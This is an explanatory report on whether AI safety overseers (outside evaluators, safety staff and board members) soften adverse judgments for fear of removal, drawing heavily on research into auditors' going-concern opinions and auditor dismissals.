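# The threat of removal and adverse safety judgments by AI overseers

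## Who judges the safety of AI systems, and who can remove them?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rely on various people to judge whether their systems and practices are safe. Some work for outside organisations that test models before release. Others work on the companies' own safety teams or sit on their boards of directors. Here, an overseer is anyone whose job includes making these judgments.

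Most overseers judge a company that can remove them. It can dismiss them, decline to renew their contract, withdraw their access to its models, or remove them from its board. An overseer who reaches an adverse judgment, meaning a finding that the company would rather not receive or see published, may therefore risk their own position. AI researchers have not got far in testing whether this makes overseers hold back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up independent bodies that would check AI companies, lists when, why and how evaluators "can be swayed from delivering impartial evaluations" among the matters still needing research. Researchers have studied much the same problem in detail in company auditing, where it has existed for far longer.

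### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or examine its practices without being its employees. They include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, private firms, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a few hundred people work full time as outside evaluators of the most advanced AI, most of them in a handful of organisations.

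In most cases, developers choose who assesses their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and giving them "only the minimum information necessary". The two sides agree on terms case by case in confidential contracts. New laws do not always change who chooses the assessor. Under Illinois' SB 315, the developer itself hires the auditor.

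Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of the private organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues. But for many evaluators, access probably matters at least as much as money. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models cannot do its work once a developer stops supplying them, even if that developer never paid it.

An adverse judgment from an outside evaluator might be a report that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, that a safeguard fails under pressure, or that the developer's evidence does not support its claim of safety. A developer that dislikes the report can let the contract lapse, withhold the next model, shorten the testing period, or narrow the scope to subjects where it expects no trouble, so it rarely needs to dismiss anyone. Brundage and colleagues report that testing periods seldom exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days, so a further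 cut could easily look like a scheduling problem. They also note that system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, sometimes don't name the evaluators. The public has no way to notice when an unnamed evaluator drops out.

Researchers who probe models on their own initiative, without a contract, also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The paper also reports that some scholars have called for a legal safe harbour to protect them.

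Embedded assessments are a newer arrangement in which outside evaluators get access like that of employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, as METR did at Anthropic in March 2026. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this permits deeper scrutiny than testing a model from outside. It also means the developer has more access that it could withdraw.

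### Safety staff

Developers employ people to test models for dangerous abilities, study whether models behave as intended, and advise on releases. The company hires and pays them, often partly in shares.

Adverse judgments by a company's internal safety teams usually stay inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical two-stage process. The teams first assess whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by giving substantial help with developing biological weapons. If it does, they assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the company to proceed. An adverse judgment at either stage may delay a product.

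Dismissal is the most visible way to remove an overseer, as happened at OpenAI in October 2026. Most US employers can dismiss staff at any time without giving a reason, so long as the real reason is not unlawful. Managers can also end a critic's oversight role while keeping them on salary, by moving them to another project, leaving them out of release meetings, refusing the computing power their tests need, or dissolving their team.

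### Board and safety committee members

A board of directors can, at least on paper, stop a release or replace the chief executive. Some developers have given a particular body a role in safety, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues name both as bodies that should receive evaluators' serious or unresolved concerns.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually from candidates the existing board nominates, and the company pays the directors' fees. Nonprofit boards commonly choose their own new members. A director might express an adverse safety judgment by voting against a launch, demanding more testing, or recording a dissent in the minutes. The people who elect directors can vote them out. Short of that, fellow directors can decline to renominate a director, change a committee's membership, or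 restrict what the committee sees.

### What a company auditor does

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish financial statements, and in the United States an outside auditor must examine many of them. *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains that management prepares the statements and an independent accountant audits them. The auditor inspects books and records, looks into the company's internal controls, and writes a report giving an opinion on whether the statements are fair. The audit is meant to give investors and lenders more to rely on than management's word.

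The company still chooses and pays the auditor. For companies listed on US exchanges, a federal regulation (*§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations) gives that choice to the board's audit committee rather than to management. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work, settles its disagreements with management, and decides whether to keep it. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company. The chief executive therefore cannot formally dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome report, but a committee of the company's own board can.

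Most audits end in what accountants call an unqualified opinion. Under *AS 3101*, a standard enforced by the PCAOB, the US regulator of audit firms, this means that the financial statements present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". If the auditor cannot say that, it may qualify the opinion with an exception, give a negative opinion, or decline to give one.

### The going-concern opinion

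An auditor may find a company's accounts fair and still doubt that the company will last. A "going concern" is a business that will carry on operating, and a going-concern opinion is the auditor's published warning of substantial doubt that the company will do so. A clean opinion contains neither this warning nor any qualification. An unqualified opinion is not always clean, because a going-concern warning can appear directly below it.

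The PCAOB's *AS 2415* sets out how an auditor decides whether to issue a going-concern warning. The auditor first considers whether evidence from the rest of the audit, such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer, could raise substantial doubt that the company will stay in business over a period of at most one year beyond the date of the financial statements. If so, the auditor examines management's plans to borrow, sell assets or cut spending, and judges whether they are likely to work. If doubt remains, the auditor's report must include a paragraph with the words "substantial doubt" and "going concern".

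The auditor's warning cannot use conditional wording, such as "there may be substantial doubt if losses continue." This rule prevents one obvious way of softening the message, and it leaves a published record that researchers can code as yes or no. Auditors still have discretion, most of all at the previous step, when they assess management's rescue plan. An auditor who would prefer not to warn can find the plan convincing.

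Clients have good reason to dislike the opinion, which US companies must disclose in their annual filings. Lenders may then withdraw credit lines or charge more for them. Anna Pinedo, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, has also pointed to stricter loan conditions, credit downgrades and damaged relations with customers. The worst fear is that the warning itself will cause the company to fail.

Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, tried to measure that last effect. They defined it as the probability of bankruptcy if companies received the warning, divided by the probability if the same companies did not. A ratio above one means that the warnings cause some bankruptcies. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one company, and auditors see confidential documents that researchers do not, so a high failure rate among warned companies might only show that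 auditors are well informed. Comparing the clients of stricter and more lenient auditors does not solve this, because companies choose their auditors. The researchers therefore used more than 20,000 observations of publicly traded US companies to calculate the effect under different assumptions about how much private information auditors have. They found evidence that the warnings cause some bankruptcies under plausible assumptions. The result depends on those assumptions, but managers can be angry with their auditor without proof that a warning does harm.

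Auditors' going-concern warnings help predict bankruptcy. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction*, which covers US companies from 1992 to 2018, found that a going-concern opinion was associated with a 20% to 56% higher probability of bankruptcy, after accounting for financial analysts' forecasts. Yet most warned companies do not fail at once. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* examined 2,921 first-time warnings in the United States between 1999 and 2015 and found that 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year, so the others could say that the warning had been unnecessary.

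Researchers call it a "type I error" when an auditor warns that a company may fail and it survives, and a "type II error" when the auditor gives no warning and the company fails. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) uses both terms but cautions that neither outcome is really a mistake by the auditor. Professional standards require a judgment about doubt, and the PCAOB states that an auditor is not responsible for predicting the future. A going-concern opinion is thus a forecast only in a loose sense, and the auditor's doubt may have been justified even if the company narrowly survived.

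### Why auditing is the closest parallel

An auditor who issues a going-concern opinion publicly warns that a company may fail. The auditor is an outsider with access to the company's private information, and the company pays the auditor and can dismiss it. An outside AI evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous is in much the same position. Brundage and colleagues looked for lessons in food safety, aviation, consumer products, computer security and finance, and thought that financial auditing offered perhaps the richest set of comparisons, including cautionary ones.

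Auditing is also unusually easy to study. There are thousands of companies, the audit opinions are public, and researchers can check them against later bankruptcies. Geiger and colleagues reviewed 172 studies of going-concern opinions, nearly all from 2012 to 2019, and 153 of those studies used archival data rather than experiments or surveys. Warnings about AI can seldom be tested as clearly, because a developer that heeds a warning may prevent the harm, and a real danger may not materialise that year.

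The comparison with auditors is imperfect. An especially important difference seems to be that a listed company that dislikes its auditor has to find another, while an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator can often use fewer evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe participation in outside assessment as mostly voluntary. AI evaluators have no fixed phrase like "substantial doubt" that they must either use or omit, so they can more easily soften a finding by degrees. The comparison also fits outside evaluators better than safety staff or directors, who belong to the company they judge and may risk losing a career there rather than one client among many.

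### Chilling, selection and removal for good reasons

One possible cause of a shortage of published warnings is a chilling effect, in which overseers withhold, soften or delay adverse judgments for fear of removal. This can happen without anyone making a threat or losing a job. Brundage and colleagues observe that even an evaluator whose fee does not depend on its findings may believe that they will affect its future work or access. If the fear is strong enough, there may be hardly any dismissals, because overseers never give the company cause for one. A low dismissal rate is therefore poor evidence that overseers feel free to speak.

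When the company replaces overseers who judge harshly with lenient ones, this selection effect makes the published judgments milder, even though no individual has changed their mind.

Chilling and selection can produce the same number of public warnings. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 troubled companies each have a different auditor, and 30 of those auditors believe a warning is due. With chilling, ten of the 30 keep quiet for fear of losing the client, and the public sees 20 warnings. With selection, all 30 speak up, but ten of their clients respond by hiring auditors who sincerely see no substantial doubt. If nothing else changes, the public sees 20 warnings the following year. Because the totals match, a study of chilling has to examine whether overseers who stayed warn less when they have more to lose. To detect selection, researchers have to follow a company through a change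 of overseer and estimate what the old one would have said.

Some removals are deserved, and a rule against removing any overseer would also protect incompetent ones. Companies replace auditors who miss errors, charge too much or lack the expertise that a growing business needs. AI developers can have similar reasons to remove outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators' methods vary in quality, and it expects evaluators to show that they can keep sensitive material secure.

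In the data, good and bad reasons for changing auditors tend to occur together. A company that is running out of money is more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, and it also has an honest reason to look for a cheaper auditor. If such companies often change auditors after receiving that opinion, the opinion may not be the cause. A fair test has to compare them with companies in equally bad shape whose auditors gave a clean opinion.

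## Why would the threat of removal change a judgment?

An auditor who could earn as much elsewhere loses nothing when a client leaves, so economists who study auditor independence start by asking what makes a client worth keeping. Linda DeAngelo gave the best-known answer in 1981, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

DeAngelo assumed that auditing a given company gets cheaper after the first year, when the auditor does much of the work of learning the business and its records. A rival would have to pay for that learning again, so the existing auditor can charge more than its own costs without being undercut. Audit firms expect these profits, so they compete for new clients by offering a first-year fee below cost, a practice known as low-balling, and recover the loss from later fees.

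The later profits are quasi-rents, meaning the profits an auditor expects from keeping a client beyond what it could earn from the next best use of its time. The auditor may make only a normal return over the whole relationship. But the client still has bargaining power, because it can take away the future profits at any time and the auditor cannot recover its first-year loss by leaving.

The evidence for parts of this account is weak. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, found significant bias in how researchers had tested for first-year discounts. But the threat of removal can matter even without low-balling, as long as the client is worth more to the auditor than the alternatives. Consulting work can also make a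 client worth more. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) reported in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* that the six largest accounting firms earned $1 billion in 1996 from consulting for companies they also audited.

### When softening pays

Suppose an auditor believes that a going-concern warning is due and is tempted to give a clean opinion instead. If the auditor cares only about money, softening pays when:

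(rise in chance of removal × value of the relationship) > (chance of exposure × penalty)

The left side is what the auditor expects to lose by being honest. It includes only the increase in the chance of removal, because the client might have left anyway. The right side is what the auditor expects to lose by softening the judgment. The penalty includes damages, fines and the loss of other clients.

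Suppose a client is worth $200,000 a year more to an auditor than the next best use of the auditor's time, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at 10% interest the first year's profit is worth $200,000 / 1.1, the second year's $200,000 / 1.1², and so on. The total is about $758,000.

An adverse report would raise the chance of removal from 10% to 30%. The expected loss from reporting honestly is therefore 20% of $758,000, or about $152,000. If exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, softening the report pays only when the chance of exposure is below about 7.6% ($152,000 divided by $2 million).

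Most proposed protections for auditors work on one term of the condition. The sizes of the changes below are also invented.

| Protection | Term it changes | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6% |
| Mandatory rotation, with two years left to serve | Value of the relationship falls to $347,000 | 3.5% |
| Dismissal disclosure that makes the client hesitate | Rise in chance of removal falls from 20 to 5 percentage points | 1.9% |
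| Heavier legal liability | Penalty doubles to $4 million | 3.8% |
| More inspections | Chance of exposure rises | 7.6%, but the real chance is more likely to be above it |
| An outside body chooses the auditor | Rise in chance of removal falls to zero, if the client has no influence | Never pays |

DeAngelo saw the auditor's other clients as an important protection. An auditor who bends the rules to please one client may lose others if this is exposed, so the quasi-rents from those other clients act as what she called a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose that every client is worth the same and that exposure would drive away half of the others. With the same 20-point rise in the chance of removal, an auditor with two other clients gains from softening whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. With twenty other clients, the auditor gains only when that chance is below 2%. DeAngelo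 concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

It is less clear that this protects the judgment of the person who runs the audit. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the research on firm size as inconclusive and notes that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm could easily do without it. The partner may bear most of the loss from an honest judgment but share the penalty for a softened one with the whole firm.

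The bond also works only if clients want a credible auditor. If an AI evaluator tests models for three developers and is lenient with one, it has only two other clients to lose, and those two might not mind if they found out.

### When the threat is credible

The calculation above takes the rise in the chance of removal as given. *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) is part of a line of work on when a client's threat to replace its auditor is credible. A client gains little by switching if every other auditor would issue the same warning, so the threat is credible only when a replacement might reach a different view. Auditors should therefore be fairly safe in clear cases and most exposed in borderline ones, such as deciding whether management's rescue plan is good enough.

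Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (1997), in *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions*, applied game theory to going-concern opinions. In their model, a client can try to avoid the warning by switching auditors. The client is more willing to switch when auditors' judgments are likely to differ, and the auditor is less willing to warn when the threat of dismissal is more credible. Both tendencies grow stronger if the warning makes the company more likely to fail. This makes sense, because a client that expects the warning to ruin it has a strong reason to avoid it, and an auditor has little to gain from a client bankrupted by the warning.

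Investors' reactions affect how credible the threat is. In Siew Hong Teoh's 1992 model, auditors anticipate dismissal when they decide what to report, and investors take this into account when they interpret a change of auditor. If investors suspect that a company dropped its auditor to escape a warning, they may treat the change as bad news, and the company gains less from it. They may also become more suspicious of companies that keep their auditors, because a clean opinion is weaker evidence if auditors often give in to threats.

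A company that dismisses its auditor after bad news may, however, be right that the auditor has misjudged it, rather than trying to hide something. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) models a company that knows replacing its auditor will affect what outsiders think of it. If the company and its auditor have the same information, and the financial statements can convey it, the company generally keeps its auditor. Replacing the auditor becomes worthwhile when the company knows more than the auditor and the published reports reflect only what the auditor knows. In that case, replacement is most likely when the company's own information is favourable and the auditor's is unfavourable.

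*An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* gives another innocent explanation, in which the new auditor knows too little about the client. In this model, the existing auditor knows how costly and risky the client is to audit, but a rival bidding for the work does not. The rival is therefore most likely to win the clients that are worse than they look, which are also the clients for which an auditor is most likely to approve a favourable report by mistake. Companies that switch end up with lower expected fees and more favourable reports, even if nobody was trying to get a better opinion.

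When a company replaces a critical overseer and then gets a milder report, outsiders may find it hard to tell why. The company may have wanted a more lenient overseer. It may also have been right that the old overseer was mistaken, or the new one may have missed the problem.

### Why rare dismissals prove little

If the threat of removal silences every auditor, clients have no warnings to punish. A threat that silences only some auditors is harder to spot. Suppose 30 auditors each believe that a warning is due. As before, each client is worth $758,000 and the penalty for exposure is $2 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000. An auditor is then better off financially staying silent whenever a warning would raise the chance of removal by more than about 13 percentage points.

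Now suppose that 15 of the clients are vindictive, and a warning would make them 60 points more likely to dismiss their auditor, while the other 15 would be only 5 points more likely to do so. The auditors of the vindictive clients keep quiet, so the threat has silenced half of the auditors. The other half issue their warnings and can expect less than one extra dismissal between them. A researcher who compared the warned companies with similar companies that got clean opinions would find a rise of about 5 points and might well conclude that auditors have little to fear.

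The measured rise in dismissals after warnings probably understates the threat, because it comes from the auditors who felt safe enough to warn. A high rate doesn't prove a strong chilling effect, since every auditor dismissed for a warning must have issued one. A low rate is also consistent with companies rarely retaliating and auditors knowing it, so the rate alone can't show whether the chilling effect is strong or weak.

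### Reputation, liability and professional norms

Antle and colleagues made the strongest case that auditors can withstand these pressures, in a report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own body. They argued that people who worry about one client's influence consider only part of what auditors have at stake.

Antle and colleagues reasoned that honest companies want independent auditors, so a firm that damages its reputation with one client puts all of its audit income at risk. The six largest accounting firms had audit revenues of more than $6 billion in 1996, and their partners had over $3.5 billion of their own capital invested. In 1993, the six firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence. Litigation losses contributed to the 1990 bankruptcy of Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest accounting firm.

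A large client is worth more to its auditor, which should make the auditor more tempted to soften its judgments, but the client's collapse would also attract more lawsuits and publicity. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study submitted to the SEC, compared these two pressures. Among companies that might have been in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern opinions. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that leave managers some room to adjust reported profit. The study presents both results as evidence that auditors were protecting their reputations.

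The history of Arthur Andersen, one of the six firms, is evidence against the argument. Andersen audited Enron, whose collapse shook public trust in auditing, and shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. An audit firm could hardly face a larger penalty, yet the prospect of it did not prevent the failure. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also noted that a 1995 change in US law had considerably reduced the damages that accounting firms might have to pay, by making each firm liable only for its own share of the harm.

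Professional norms can keep auditors from softening a judgment even when they don't fear exposure. Under the American Institute's code, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, members must not "subordinate" their judgment to others. For a conscientious auditor, the right side of the condition above also includes the distress of being dishonest. If signing a report they don't believe would trouble them more than losing $152,000, the auditor in the example won't soften the judgment, however small the chance of exposure.

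This probably has a real effect, which the simple model leaves out, but it only helps auditors who notice that they are about to be dishonest.

### Bias without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued that most compromised auditors never make a calculation like the one above. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without realising. An auditor who wants to keep a client may therefore come to believe sincerely that the client's rescue plan will work. The researchers called this process "moral seduction".

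The researchers suggested that auditors come to approve violations gradually. One year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering it up together. This sequence is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, and they did not trace it in any particular audit.

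*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of the theory on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US firms. Each read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

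The difference is modest, but only the imaginary employer changed. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and the title on their consent form was "Auditor independence and bias". Their own estimates of the correct figures also leaned towards the company that had hired them, though that difference was not statistically significant. Having auditors work out their own figure before seeing the company's did not significantly reduce their bias.

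A second experiment came closer to the threat of removal. The researchers put 112 people, recruited through newspapers and flyers, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and each of them had an agent as an adviser. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth, with a bonus for coming close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but greatly underestimated how much.

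Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's result, and some relied on the client for future business worth up to $10. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Agents with fixed fees were also biased, although they gained nothing by it.

If this result holds for professionals, some of the bias comes simply from working for a client, and would remain even if the client could not dismiss anyone. But the evidence for this is weak, because there were only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and $10 is a poor substitute for a major account. The agents also began as open advocates for one side, which auditors are not supposed to be.

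On the psychological account, auditors who sincerely believe in a client's rescue plan don't think they are softening their judgment, so they see no offence for anyone to expose. Doubling the penalty would therefore not change that judgment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman add that even a severe punishment has less influence when it is distant and uncertain, while the pressures of the job are immediate.

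Bias is also harder to prove when it is unconscious. Antle and colleagues found it reassuring that, of 610 claims against the six largest firms, at most three alleged that consulting work had impaired the auditor's independence. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues replied that auditors who are unaware of their bias will not leave incriminating memos. That is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to refute from court records, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments and statistical comparisons.

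Other protections look more promising if the bias is unconscious. Besides reducing the value of the client, rotation brings in an auditor with no earlier decisions to defend. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also favoured review by respected people within the firm whose opinions the auditor cannot easily guess, since people tend to think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to such an audience. The reviewers need protection too. Andersen had an internal review group, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

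Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, though they had conceded in their original paper that there was only indirect evidence that companies' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

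## Are auditors replaced more often after a going-concern opinion?

In most studies, companies changed auditors more often after a going-concern opinion. It is less clear how much of this is retaliation, because a company in trouble has other reasons to look for a new auditor, and its auditor may have reasons to leave.

### Early comparisons

In the early 1970s, clients of the Big Eight, then the largest US audit firms, rarely changed auditors. *How independent are the independent auditors* examined 1,800 Big Eight audits from 1971 to 1973. The auditors qualified 14% of their opinions on substantive grounds, yet the 600 companies in the sample changed auditors only 23 times, mostly because the companies had grown. This suggests auditors had little reason to fear being replaced, but 23 changes are too few to show whether companies with qualified opinions were more likely to switch.

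Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies in a random sample of SEC registrants switched auditors more often after a qualified opinion than after other opinions. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) found the same in a small sample of Hong Kong companies between 1981 and 1988. Large companies in that sample were less likely to switch.

*Incidence of Qualified Opinions and the Effects on Auditor Switching* found no relationship between qualified opinions and auditor changes among companies listed in Malaysia. However, many of the qualifications were minor, and few companies would dismiss an auditor over a minor one. I expect a going-concern opinion to provoke a stronger reaction, since it can frighten lenders and customers.

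Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama studied going-concern opinions in 1998. According to a later review by Geiger and colleagues, the study found that companies that received such an opinion and survived were significantly more likely to have a different auditor for their next audit.

### Comparing companies in equally bad shape

To separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of financial distress, researchers match each company that received a going-concern opinion with a similarly distressed one that received a clean opinion. They compare how many companies in each group change auditors.

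*Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions* (Carey, Geiger and O'Connell, 2008) compares every Australian company that received its first going-concern opinion between 1994 and 1997 with distressed companies that received clean opinions. The companies that received going-concern opinions switched auditors more often. Their auditors also lost a larger share of fees, counting both clients that switched and clients that failed.

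The researchers looked only at first-time warnings, which makes sense for measuring retaliation. A client that kept its auditor after one warning has shown it can tolerate them, so including repeat warnings would probably make clients look more forgiving than they are.

In *Lost revenues associated with going concern modified opinions in the Swedish audit market*, Svanberg and Öhman (2014) used a similar design, matching small Swedish companies that received their first warning in 2009 with companies of similar size and financial condition in the same industries. Each group had 93 companies, according to *Revisorers fortlevnadsbedömningar* (Öhman, 2015), a summary in Swedish.

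In Sweden, too, companies that received a going-concern opinion were more likely to switch auditors. Their auditors lost proportionately more fees through both switching and bankruptcy. Svanberg and Öhman concluded that concerns about auditors' financial dependence on their clients extend to small clients, even though an auditor might seem to have little at stake in any one of them.

### Saving on fees

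A company that is short of cash may want a cheaper auditor regardless of its current auditor's opinion. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, notes that earlier researchers found that both adverse opinions and auditor changes were more common among distressed companies and among small ones.

Matching removes this problem if the companies with clean opinions are just as short of money. But researchers can match companies only on what they can see, mostly published accounts, and auditors often know more. Svanberg and Öhman acknowledged that they might have missed other differences that affect auditor switching or bankruptcy.

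The survival figures give some reason to think that some of the extra switching had nothing to do with the opinion. By 2012, 73 of the 93 warned Swedish companies were still active, compared with 89 of the 93 in the other group, according to Öhman. The warnings may have caused some companies to fail. But the auditors may instead have correctly identified the companies in the worst condition, and those companies would also have had more reason to look for a cheaper audit.

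Carey and colleagues found no evidence that the warned Australian companies were more likely to fail than the matched ones. This makes the comparison somewhat more convincing because it suggests that the two groups were in similar condition, though the study could have missed a real difference in failure rates.

### Auditors who leave by choice

Some auditors resign because a client has become too risky. If the client collapses, investors may sue the auditor, and the expected cost of a lawsuit can exceed the audit fee. A study that counts every change of auditor will miscount these resignations as punishments.

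*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (Her, Howard and Son, 2019) examined auditor changes between 2003 and 2014. It classed a change as "planned" if it came after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and as "abrupt" otherwise. Abrupt changes were more likely to be resignations, and the companies involved were more likely to have weak internal controls and to lose their stock exchange listing the following year. Auditors thus seem to resign from some of the companies that are most likely to deserve a warning.

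Researchers can deal with this by separating dismissals from resignations. US-listed companies must announce a change of auditor on Form 8-K, which usually shows who ended the relationship. Lennox checked each change from 1996 to 1998 against this form and excluded resignations, changes by mutual agreement, and cases where the form was unclear or the company and auditor gave conflicting accounts. This left 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor, a dismissal rate of 4.3%.

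The labels are imperfect because a company can ask its auditor to resign and then report a resignation. Lennox thought this was uncommon, because earlier research had found clear differences between reported resignations and dismissals. Still, leaving out resignations may discard a few real removals.

The Australian and Swedish results cover all changes of auditor, not only dismissals, so some of the lost fees may have come from clients the auditors were glad to see go.

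### Clients that go bankrupt

Bankruptcy can hide retaliation, because a company that no longer exists cannot hire a new auditor. Suppose 100 companies receive a going-concern opinion and 100 similar companies do not. Before the next audit, 20 companies in the first group and five in the second fail. Among the survivors, 16 of the 80 companies that received the opinion (20%) and 15 of the 95 others (16%) change auditors. If the failed companies are included, the rates are 16% and 15%, and the difference nearly disappears.

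Among all 100 companies in each group, the switching rates are 16% and 15%, which looks like almost no effect. Among the survivors, the rates are 20% (16 of 80) and about 16% (15 of 95). Comparing survivors is therefore better, as in the 1998 result on going-concern opinions.

That comparison also has a weakness, because companies that survive a warning have the best grounds for thinking their auditor was wrong. Some may switch out of honest disagreement rather than spite.

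Bankruptcy also complicates the evidence on fees. An auditor whose client fails loses all future fees from it, but the warning caused that loss only if it contributed to the failure. If the company would have failed anyway, the auditor would have lost the same fees after a clean opinion, and might have been sued as well. The fees lost through switching are therefore the better measure of what a warning costs. In Sweden, auditors who warned lost more fees through switching, even when the researchers counted bankruptcies separately.

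### Dismissals before the opinion

All of these comparisons start with a published opinion, so they can't count clients that dismiss their auditor to prevent one. Suffolk Bancorp, a US bank, dismissed its auditor, Grant Thornton, in January 2012, after the bank's financial year had ended but before the auditor had reported on it. The bank disclosed a disagreement about how management calculated part of its allowance for bad loans, but said this was not why it had dismissed the auditor.

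In *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, Kim, Mande and Son (2023) found that about 10% of auditor switches between 2003 and 2017 happened while the annual audit was under way. These companies were riskier than others that switched, and more likely to receive a going-concern opinion in their first year with the new auditor.

Some of these auditors resigned, and some of the companies may have had innocent reasons for the change. But if a client dismissed an auditor that was about to issue a warning, the dismissal would appear in the data as a change after a clean opinion. This would make the measured effect of going-concern opinions too small. The problems with fees and resignations bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and I don't know which bias is larger.

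### Losing other clients

An auditor's report on one company may also discourage other companies from hiring that auditor. Cowle and Rowe (2022) tested this in *Don't Make Me Look Bad* using opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of many public companies must report serious weaknesses in these controls. Such a report is called an adverse internal control opinion.

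Earlier research examined how companies respond to receiving an adverse opinion. Cowle and Rowe studied whether companies that had not received one avoided the local audit offices that issued more of them. Those offices grew more slowly. *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, a summary by Colorado State University, reports that adverse opinions were linked to a 2.8% lower growth rate in the number of clients and to 4.2% lower audit fees.

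These figures come from comparing offices, and an office in a struggling region might both find more weaknesses and attract fewer clients. Two other results make reputation a more likely explanation. The effect was stronger when the criticised company was prominent, which made other companies more likely to hear about the criticism. Strict auditors also recovered some of their lost growth when they later issued fewer adverse opinions.

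The exact size of the effect is less certain. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* described an earlier version of the research, covering 358 US audit firms over 13 years. In that version, firms' client growth was 2.2% lower for each flaw they reported, and their revenue grew 8% less than that of competitors that reported none.

This complicates DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients act as a bond against cheating. If many of those clients prefer a lenient auditor, having more of them gives the auditor more to lose from honesty. Both effects could exist, since a company may like an easy audit but not want its auditor to be named in a scandal.

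The individual partner can also face consequences within the audit firm. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, found that partners running US audits who issued an adverse internal control opinion were more likely to be reassigned, and tended to end up with lower audit fees and less access to prestigious clients. The effects appeared stronger when the criticised client was economically important, and at firms outside the Big Four (the four largest audit firms).

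A firm may reassign a partner simply to calm an angry client, without meaning to punish the partner. But colleagues who see it happen have much the same reason to hold back criticism as if it were a punishment. Reassignment also lets a client get rid of a critical partner without changing audit firms, so studies of auditor switching would not count it.

### Removal for being too lenient

Companies sometimes dismiss auditors for missing problems. A restatement is a correction to financial statements a company has already published, so it often means the auditor approved accounts containing a serious error. *Do Financial Restatements Lead to Auditor Changes?* found that auditor changes became more likely after restatements. It argued that companies switch auditors to improve their audits and win back investors' trust.

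Hennes, Leone and Miller (2013) found in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* that boards were more likely to dismiss the auditor after more severe restatements. Boards tended to replace both executives and the auditor, rather than only one of them.

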